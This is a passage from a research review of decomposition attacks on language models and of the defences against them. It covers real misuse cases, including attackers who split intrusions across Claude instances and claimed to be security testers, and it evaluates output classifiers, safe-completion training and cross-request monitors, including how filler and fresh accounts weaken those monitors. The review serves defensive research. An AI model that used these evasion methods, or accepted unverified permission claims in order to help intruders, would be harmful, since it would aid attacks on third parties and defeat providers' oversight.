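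Many of them lied about their purpose, which is a different problem for a filter than splitting. Suppose the service that prohibits help with robots makes an exception for licensed manufacturers. Someone could claim to work for one and ask for the whole assembly plan. The filter would receive the entire task, and the right decision would depend on whether the claim was true. Identity checks might settle that, but they would help less with the three separate questions on batteries, torque and sensors, because the person asking those doesn't have to claim anything. A real case is therefore evidence about splitting only if there is some reason to think the requests got through because they were split, and not because of a false claim or a change of wording.

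### The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

Kothamasu and colleagues cite the best-known case as evidence that the threat is real. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

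The attackers built a program that split each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The program kept track of the attack and combined the results from many sessions, which is the composer's role in Liao and colleagues' theorem. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

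This looks like a decomposition attack, but the attackers also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Security firms do run such tests for clients, so the story could make a suspicious task look legitimate. Some of the tasks probably would have looked suspicious without it. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours on a sequence that ended with sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. Anyone who read the whole sequence and did not believe the story would have had strong evidence of an intrusion.

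Anthropic describes only the combination of task splitting and a false role, so the two effects can't be separated. That would require knowing how often Claude accepted the work with each alone, with both and with neither. The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers split tasks, but it only weakly supports the claim that splitting itself defeated the safeguards.

Anthropic attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack", which does not quite support the claim, sometimes made, that the case was a success for monitoring across sessions. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human user could match. Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as they identified them. They must have connected evidence from different accounts to do this, but only after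 the first alert. Volume can expose an attack on 30 organisations, but it would be much less likely to expose someone who needs six requests, the average for a task in DECOMPBENCH. Researchers have built experimental monitors that join evidence across accounts to find such cases, and Anthropic writes that it is developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

Outsiders can check little of this. Only Anthropic has the conversations, so only Anthropic can confirm that the separate tasks looked legitimate, how much of the work Claude did, and what set off the alert. The attacked organisations could confirm their own intrusions, but Anthropic doesn't name them. It published no prompts, no count of refusals and no evidence for the attribution to China. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so if the attackers took some steps to another company's model because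 Claude had refused them, Anthropic's records would not show it.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. This detail agrees with the controlled tests in DECOMPBENCH, where agents failed more often through mistakes than through refusals.

### Prompt logs that attackers left exposed

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave records of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Researchers who obtain an attacker's records can study the attack without relying on the provider's account of it. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, is based on such records. The hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

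Talos does not give the total number of logs. It calls the collection "a significant corpus" and counts sessions in only three cases, which had 64, 5 and 2 sessions. Session counts are a poor guide to the amount of material, because the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in the case with two sessions. In another case, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversations.

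The safeguards offered little protection, and the attackers rarely needed clever methods. One of the most common was claiming to own the target. Other attackers described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people who report flaws. Some wrote a general permission into the assistant's memory that applied to every later session. Talos also lists splitting work across sessions and files and calls it effective, but gives no count for any of these methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* focuses on splitting, although Talos says that "most of the time" the user simply claimed to have permission.

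The individual cases bear this out:

| Case | What the user relied on | How the assistant responded |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for flooding networks with traffic | A claim to be testing a home network | Built the basic tool, then objected repeatedly as signs of real misuse appeared |
| A bulk-email system | A claim that the addresses belonged to the user's own former members | Objected, then reversed its judgement |
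| Attacks on apps within Telegram | An agent with the persona of a criminal hacker | Refused, after which an uncensored model did the work |
| Tests of Brazilian websites | Claims to own the site or server | Refused some requests and carried out others |
| Unpaid access to AI services and camera feeds | A claim to be taking part in a security competition | Did most of the technical work |
| Hephaestus, an automated intrusion framework | Narrow tasks for many agents, in neutral wording | Raised few objections or none |

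Of these, only Hephaestus clearly involves decomposition. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent had the full objective. Cisco Talos calls this division the framework's core evasion technique. It also found that the operators had compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Even here, the neutral wording may have helped the requests get through, as indirect wording did in Karne's tests. Talos also notes that a framework of this type faces no safeguards if it runs on an uncensored local model, so the lack of objections is informative only where the agents used guarded models. Developers of harmless agent systems also give each agent a narrow task, because this makes long jobs easier to automate, and Talos writes that dividing the work also let Hephaestus run unattended. The work in Anthropic's case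 could have been divided for the same reason. An attack can consist of many innocent-looking tasks even if nobody split it to get past a filter.

The traffic-flooding case is closer to gradual escalation, because the assistant could read the earlier messages. It eventually recognised the problem and kept objecting, but only after it had supplied the basic tool. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could also act too late. If it flags the user after the last useful answer, it is counted as catching the attack but prevents very little.

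In the bulk-email case, the assistant could see the whole task and at first accurately described it as close to phishing. It reversed this assessment after one unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and even supplied an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim. Joining sessions would not have helped, because the missing fact was outside the conversation. Talos found evidence against the claim in old public complaints about the website.

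In the Telegram case, the guarded model refused, and the attacker got what he wanted from an uncensored one, apparently with little loss of quality. The guarded model would therefore have given him little additional misuse uplift, as in Brown and colleagues' tests with large open models.

The logs also contain benign requests that resemble the malicious ones, which the laboratory studies mostly had to construct. One user was apparently a legitimate researcher in a real, private bug bounty. His instructions listed which systems he was allowed to test, and the assistant helped him document more than 40 findings. An intruder would also take many of his steps, such as mapping a website's features and looking for exposed passwords. In other cases, Talos's specialists had the full logs and still could not determine whether the user had a client's permission or had invented one, so a prompt filter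 that sees only a single message is unlikely to be able to tell.

All of this evidence comes from people who carelessly left their files exposed. More careful attackers, who would be missing from the sample, may split tasks more often or more skillfully. Talos also chose its cases to show the range of what it found, so the proportions in the table can't be generalized to all attackers. A log on the user's machine might not record an alert inside the AI company or a later ban.

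### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, each with two randomly assigned platforms. All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

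These results matter for safeguards in general, but their relevance to splitting depends on how the investigators got them. GAO says only that it used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), GAO withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

The details made public point to methods other than splitting a request into harmless parts. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers. That resembles gradual escalation. In a letter to GAO quoted by Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content "by misrepresenting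 the purpose of a request", although it was unable to verify GAO's findings.

The results don't look much like decomposition either. According to the web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the information. An output filter has far more to detect when the platform itself puts together a target, a method and a time.

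Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. The other 322 may have been permissible answers that became dangerous only in combination. It is also possible that those three contained most of the dangerous detail, or that OpenAI's policy allows things that GAO counted as harmful. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the transcripts, so the tests should not count as evidence about splitting.

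GAO's results are also a limited measure of safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once and did not disclose which one produced which plan. Four successes in four attempts show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they do. According to Raw Story, the companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show what the same people could have found with a search engine. Measuring misuse uplift requires that comparison. GAO's answer, in effect, is that the platforms saved weeks or months of work, but it needed a control group to measure that saving.

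Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point in the tests, by refusing, removing material or suspending an account. But one company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Las Vegas police later said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

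Public information can still be useful if a chatbot selects the relevant part or corrects a misunderstanding, so OpenAI's reply does not prove that the help was worthless. But the police account does not establish that he learned anything he couldn't have found with an ordinary search, or that the answers changed what he was able to do. It also gives no reason to think that he divided his questions to get past a safeguard. Although he consulted a chatbot while planning violence, the case is not evidence of a successful decomposition attack.

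### Counting the cases that nobody found

Suppose a provider announces that it found 20 split attacks in a year. The true total would be about 25 if its monitoring catches 80% of them, or about 2,000 if it catches 1%. Readers can't tell which from the 20 known cases alone, and a rise to 40 the next year could mean more attacks or better detection.

The missed attacks probably also differ from the known ones. The attackers in Anthropic's case stood out because of their speed, and the people Talos studied exposed their own files. Someone who sends a few ordinary questions from several accounts and keeps the answers on a private computer shows neither sign. Sun and colleagues study this type of attack, which public case reports are least likely to include.

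Recovered logs could help with the estimate if providers cooperated. If a group like Talos identified 40 attackers' accounts and the provider had already flagged 10 of them, the provider's recall for attackers of that kind would be roughly 25%. Recall might be lower for more careful attackers, who would be harder to catch and leave fewer logs. Neither Talos nor Anthropic reports a comparison like this.

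The prompt filter's role is even harder to determine, because a real attack may get past several layers and public accounts seldom specify which of them examined a given request. Cisco Talos writes that guardrails failed, but most of the objections it describes came from the assistant during the conversation, which suggests refusal training more than a separate classifier. Anthropic likewise describes how the attackers persuaded Claude, but does not say whether a classifier checked the same requests and passed them.

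A provider could use its own records to test whether splitting a task gets it past the prompt filter. It could run the recovered requests through the filter one at a time, then repeat the test with the false claims removed, with the wording made blunter, and with the whole task stated in a single message. If the filter blocked the whole task but still passed the parts without the false claims and careful wording, splitting would be the likely reason the original requests passed. The provider could publish how often the filter blocked each version without publishing the prompts.

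## Trials of filters that read the output

Most attackers in the public cases lied about their purpose or softened their wording. Both methods disguise the request, but the answer must still contain what the attacker wants, so a filter that reads the answer may catch what a prompt filter missed. Anthropic has built classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, and OpenAI has trained its models to limit what their answers contain. Both approaches work well against some kinds of splitting, but neither company has published a test in which the attacker combines individually permissible answers elsewhere.

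### Scoring an answer during or after writing

The simplest output filter scores the finished answer once, then releases or withholds it. This lets it assess the complete text, but the user sees nothing until the model has stopped writing.

A streaming filter scores the answer while it is still being written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Anthropic. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose a service that prohibits help with robots receives a vague question, and the answer opens with general remarks about batteries. The estimate might stay near 5% until the text turns to assembling a robot, then jump to 95%. The service would then stop the answer, so the user would see the remarks about batteries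 but not the assembly steps.

To train the classifier, the researchers labelled complete answers and had it predict each answer's label from every possible beginning of that answer. During training, they gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest estimate so far, because once a service has stopped an answer, it cannot reverse that decision a few words later.

Either kind of filter can also read the request. This helps if the user has told the model to write "flour" for "battery" and "oven" for "robot", which would make the answer look like a recipe. The timing of the check determines how much text gets out, while the choice of text determines which attacks the filter can recognise:

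| Attack | Filter reads the answer alone | Filter reads the request and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of a forbidden question in one prompt, with a plain answer | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| The same fragments, with an answer in code | May miss it | Can catch it if the request explains the code |
| Gradual escalation to a forbidden answer | Can catch the final answer | Can catch the final answer |
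| Permissible questions, with answers that the attacker combines elsewhere | No forbidden answer to catch | No forbidden answer to catch |

Glukhov and colleagues likewise expect output filters to be much more useful against attacks that have to end in a forbidden answer.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of permitted and prohibited topics. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate example requests and answers for each topic, then varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They used these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

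The company tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained more than six.

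But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that blocks so much will stop many attacks whether or not it recognises them. The researchers then built a lighter version to detect requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model blocked 95% of attempts with this version and 14% without classifiers. The lighter version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking.

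Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' attacks to measure what each layer contributed. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against Claude's own refusal training. A prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had succeeded despite the prompt filter, though the sample contained only attempts to get a forbidden answer.

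### Why the later system reads the whole exchange

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that a system that judged the prompt and the answer separately was vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful question into harmless-looking segments for the model to reassemble. The second kind asked for the answer in metaphors or code words that only the request explained.

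The researchers expected a classifier that read both the prompt and the output to handle these attacks better. When the model starts to reassemble the segments, its output often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. A code word is also easier to recognise next to the request that defined it.

These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

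Reading the whole exchange with one classifier took 50% more compute than using two separate classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the larger one. In the final system, a probe on the model's activations screens the traffic instead. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that reads the exchange, and the system then combines the scores from both.

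People attacked each version with eight target questions. The table counts a success when one method got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Successes | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the separate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
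| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in the required detail. It clearly needs less computation than the first system, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation of running the model. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because there were so few successes. The final system had one in 198,000 attempts, where the first system's rate would have produced about four, and that difference could be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

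The paid programme may also have missed some attacks. Expert attackers working outside it found methods that broke the third system on all the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. Reading the exchange accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38 percentage points in 2025 to 0.05%, since the separate pair in this comparison already refused only 0.073%.

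### Training the model to limit its answers

OpenAI's approach changes the model's behaviour, so it needs no separate filter to block the answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it rely too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

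In safe-completion training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one score h measures how helpful the answer is, another score s measures how well it follows the safety policy, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, while a bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the overview. The request still matters somewhat, because the policy requires the model to refuse when the user states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

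Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, and its safe answers were more helpful. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and slightly more helpful. On openly malicious prompts, it was about as safe as the refusal-trained version and much more helpful, mostly because it suggested safe alternatives.

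The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the smaller pair of models, the new training made answers to these prompts more helpful but no safer, which suggests that other differences between o3 and GPT-5 explain part of the improvement.

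Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%.

This training could weaken a decomposition attack even if nobody works out the attacker's purpose, because a model that leaves the most usable details out of its answers to ambiguous requests gives the attacker less useful pieces to combine. But the reward depends only on a single prompt and its final response, so the training still rewards a complete answer about motor torque, which is safe on its own.

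### Delay, leaked text and lost answers

A provider that checks answers has to decide how long users should wait. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model that checks one sentence at a time, gives formulas for three arrangements. In the table, N is the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of sentences, v the model's speed in tokens per second and D the time for one check. Δ is the extra wait per sentence if a check takes longer than writing the next one, or max(0, D − N/(Mv)). The paper's average answer has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. The times in the last two columns assume a model that writes 50 tokens per second:

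| Arrangement | Total time | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer | N/v + D | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| Pause to check each sentence | N/v + MD | 0.24 seconds | 3.78 seconds |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D | 0.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

Checking in parallel adds almost nothing to the total time as long as the guard keeps up with the model. With these figures, it keeps up until the model writes more than about 280 tokens per second. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that above that speed, the guard's pace determines how fast the text reaches the reader.

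A streaming filter can still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues ran their lighter system on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts and cut each answer at the point where the output filter would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. The system failed to block another 3.3% of attempts at all. During the earlier bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one reported attack seemed to have beaten the filter until the researchers found the error.

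The guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) interrupted 95% of harmful answers and withheld 88% of their text, with a median stop 7% of the way through. The paper attributes the early stops to the harmful content being established in the first sentence or two. But each additional check gives the filter another chance to stop a harmless answer by mistake, and at the lower of its thresholds, the guard also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

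Anthropic's later system refuses far less, but a low average refusal rate over all traffic can still include frequent refusals in some subjects. If questions about biology and chemistry made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused 5% of those questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for chemistry questions than for other traffic.

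Withholding details can be as frustrating as a refusal. A person repairing a winch, for example, needs the actual torque and would get little from a general explanation. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes a test with harmless questions whose answers needed numbers, such as a temperature or a volume. ChatGPT failed on more than half of them. Its pictures were often correct while its text lacked the numbers, which the paper cites as evidence that a filter removed them after the model wrote its answer. Safe-completion training might have a similar effect, so the result does not establish which safeguard was responsible.

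### When every answer is permissible

Output filters are most useful when a harmful task contains a piece that is dangerous in itself. Some answer has to supply that piece no matter how the attacker words the requests, and a filter can block that answer even if its intended use is hidden. Blocking one essential step may be enough to make the plan fail.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate how such losses compound over a process of many steps. They assume that each step has a 95% chance of success if the model helps fully and a 50% chance if it gives half the detail. Based on their best participant's results, they also assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of success then averages 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 8% with full help to about two in a million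 with the classifiers.

This calculation assumes that the filter makes every step harder. If only five of the 50 steps require an answer that the filter would flag, the chance falls from about 8% to under 3%. If none do, it stays at 8%. The value of an output filter therefore depends on how many harmful tasks contain pieces that an attacker cannot split into harmless parts. DECOMPBENCH suggests that many agent tasks contain no such pieces, since guard models passed about 97% of the sub-requests. However, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the guard models only the requests, not what the agents did in response.

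When no piece is dangerous in itself, a better classifier or a lower threshold won't solve the problem, because the robot builder and the winch repairer can receive the same explanation of torque. Sun and colleagues distinguish the content of an answer from whether the service can connect the requests and who can combine the answers. An output filter examines only the content, which is enough when the service combines the pieces into something harmful itself, as image generators often do.

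None of the trials of Constitutional Classifiers or safe completions measures how well they stop harmful requests split into harmless parts. Some participants in Anthropic's first programme broke harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate success rate for this method. The graders also scored the guarded model's answers to the target questions, not what someone could work out from a series of permissible answers.

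Glukhov and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement by running Llama Guard 3 on both the requests and the answers in their decomposition attacks. The two filters together raised 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, depending on the attacker model and the subject. An attack typically had six exchanges, so the output filter flagged at most about 6% of the answers, and fewer if some of the flags came from the prompt filter. This is good evidence that one general-purpose guard model misses most such answers, but Anthropic's specialised classifiers might do better on answers that contain traces of the forbidden subject.

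GPT-5 had been trained to give safe completions when Brown and colleagues attacked it, and splitting the questions still worked about half the time. Without a version of GPT-5 trained only to refuse for comparison, we can't tell whether the safe-completion training reduced the attacker's score.

An output filter has more evidence to judge when the model is an agent. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that read only the agent's current message and judged the action in it. It caught 78% of the split tasks with false alarms capped at 10% of harmless runs, and its AUC was 0.90. This is much better than Llama Guard did on text, but the test favoured the monitor. The model that wrote the agent's messages had been told the harmful goal, and sometimes acted on it before the user's requests had reached that point. Most runs also included an openly harmful step, such as breaking into an account.

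Even so, the monitor would be hard to use on its own. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 127 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the task was complete in only 33% of attacks, even at the threshold that gave the best timing. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. When the same monitor could also read the earlier messages, it caught 94% of the attacks under the same cap on false alarms.

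## Trials of monitors that infer a purpose from many requests

The monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested caught more attacks when it could also read the agent's earlier messages. Those messages were all in one conversation, so they were easy to find. If an attacker opens a new chat or account for each sub-request, the monitor has to search everything the service has stored to find the related requests. A wider search can recover more of an attack, but it also returns more harmless requests that resemble it.

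### Within one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor is a separate model that reads the whole conversation, though it may act too late. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) proposes one and provides DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for testing it.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced TurnGate, which is meant to avoid this, in *One Turn Too Late*. According to the paper, TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the answer would give the user enough to take a harmful action. It therefore has to read the model's proposed answer, and everything before it, while the service can still withhold that answer.

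Suppose the robot builder asks about the battery, the motor and the sensors in one chat, and nobody could build the robot without all three answers. The right decision is to give the first two and withhold the third. Blocking earlier would turn away people who only wanted to know about batteries and motors, but after the third answer the builder would already have all the necessary information. *Conf-Guard* (2026) similarly tries to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the service stops a conversation in time.

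This approach depends on a complete record, because it releases every piece except the last. If the builder asks about the sensors in a new chat, the record there is empty and the question looks harmless again. Sun and colleagues point out that TurnGate and similar monitors achieved their good results in settings where they had access to all the exchanges from which the user combined answers. The service also has to generate an answer before TurnGate can judge it, which causes the same delay as an output filter.

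Even a complete record can cause problems if it is long. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an agent that had to read a woman's emails, work out what she owed her friends and pay them. The monitors watched for misbehaviour by the agent rather than a user, but the problem of scattered evidence is similar. In one of four types of violation, the agent divided a prohibited large payment into several small ones. The researchers padded the records with harmless searches until they exceeded 50,000 tokens, and had each monitor rate its suspicion from 1 to 5.

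The "suspicion gap" is the average suspicion rating of harmful runs minus the average for harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap fell to about zero in the longest records. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

The researchers' remedy splits the work between two models. One lists the relevant facts from the full record without judging them, and the other gives a rating based only on that list. This raised the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation in the longest records. It also avoided refusals. When asked directly to judge the runs with divided payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 80% to 100% of cases, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money.

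But a model that reads a neutral list of payments, with no comment on why they might matter, may see nothing wrong with them, and some of the ratings for divided payments were low for this reason. The weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder types of violation. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers wrote it a separate fact-finding prompt for each type of violation and gave the standard monitor one general prompt. Providers seldom know in advance which type of misuse to look for.

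### Across one account

In 2025, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that follows a single account through all its conversations. They first gave a judge model the account's most recent requests. This worked when a large share of the requests were harmful, but the judge could read only about 30 requests at a time, so an attacker could add enough harmless filler to push the earlier sub-requests beyond that limit.

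They then replaced the most recent requests with the most suspicious ones:

1. The retrained version of Llama Guard scores each new prompt by itself.
2. The service keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. A judge model reads those prompts, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service denies the user's later requests.

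Brown and colleagues tested this buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding a pattern among 30 prompts. The buffer adds fairly little overhead: a short list for each account and one more model call per request.

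The false-positive rate still rose significantly for every classifier in the test as attackers mixed in more harmless prompts. The buffer also chooses prompts by how suspicious each one looks alone, and a good decomposition makes each part look harmless. If the robot builder's three questions look no worse than the other 397 prompts in a history of 400, each has a 7.5% chance of being among the 30 that the service keeps, so the judge would seldom read even two of them together.

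One of the paper's results is probably weaker evidence for the buffer than it looks. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, the buffer's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) stayed between 13% and 19% as harmful prompts went from one in ten to one in 4,000. The single-prompt filter's precision fell almost to zero over the same range. Brown and colleagues conclude that the buffer handles filler far better. But at one harmful prompt in 4,000, a history of 400 prompts contains only 0.1 harmful prompts on average, so most of the "harmful" users would have sent nothing harmful. Unless this part of the test used much longer histories, the steady precision may mainly reflect how many of the simulated users were attackers.

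A new account starts with an empty buffer. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts still takes money and effort, and that frequent switching may look unusual. They suggest providers could make throwaway accounts harder to create by checking identities or payment details more strictly.

### Matching requests by purpose across all traffic

If a monitor can't rely on accounts, it can still compare the text of requests. An ordinary search engine given a question about a battery would find other questions about batteries, but probably not the question about sensors, which uses different words and concerns a different subject. Two groups have therefore trained small models to recognise when different requests serve the same purpose.

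*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not use account information. Bowen Sun led this work and the study of unlinkable accounts. The monitor uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar texts have similar vectors. One encoder captures the literal meaning of a request. The researchers trained the other to give the parts of a harmful task similar vectors, even when the parts look unrelated.

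For a harmful request i with vector zᵢ, the training minimises the average of

−log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

over the other parts p of the same task. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures the similarity of two vectors, j runs over every other request in the training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the training favours close matches. The expression is small when the parts of one task are close to each other and far from everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j. The training therefore pushes them away from harmful requests but does not pull them towards one another.

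The researchers also included each complete harmful task in the training data. Two parts of a task may have nothing obvious in common, but the complete task links them because each part is related to it. Without these complete tasks, the trained monitor performed much worse.

Once deployed, TwinGate handles each request as follows:

1. If the request means almost the same as an earlier one, the service repeats its earlier decision.
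2. If not, TwinGate looks for any earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful purpose, and blocks the new request if it finds one.
3. If it finds none, the request goes through.

The service stores the vectors and the decision for later comparisons. The first part of an attack normally passes because the store doesn't yet contain anything related to it. The rules also don't depend on who sent the earlier request. If the robot builder has asked about torque, TwinGate might mistake the cyclist's question about batteries for the next step of the same project and block it. If TwinGate blocks the builder's question about sensors, the stored decision would also block a hobbyist who asks the same thing later.

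The researchers tested TwinGate on data from a collection of 3.62 million requests. The collection includes about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests and the parts of about 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three language models split both the harmless and harmful tasks, so TwinGate could not use a splitter's style to distinguish them. The test tasks did not appear in the training data.

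TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of the harmless requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. On a smaller test set, a stricter rule requiring two matching earlier requests would have reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and one requiring three would have reduced it to 51%.

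The Window Monitor, a version of the conversation-reading approach, had competitive recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. It was designed to follow one conversation, but the researchers had removed all information about who sent each message, so it received a mixture of messages from unrelated people. The result shows that the monitor fails in this setting, but it is little evidence of how well it works on intact conversations.

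TwinGate's published recall includes every task in which it blocked any part, even one the attacker may not have needed. The published false-positive rate of 0.2% is per request, so someone who sends 100 unrelated harmless requests has about an 18% chance of having at least one blocked. The harmless requests in the trial came from general collections and were not chosen to match the attackers' requests. Sun and colleagues later ran a test with matched harmless requests and found that ten monitoring policies, including an adaptation of TwinGate, either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

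TwinGate is fast because its encoders have only about 400 million parameters in total. On a server with four A100 graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It took less than 300 milliseconds for 99% of requests. At 1,700 requests per second, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would mean about 290,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

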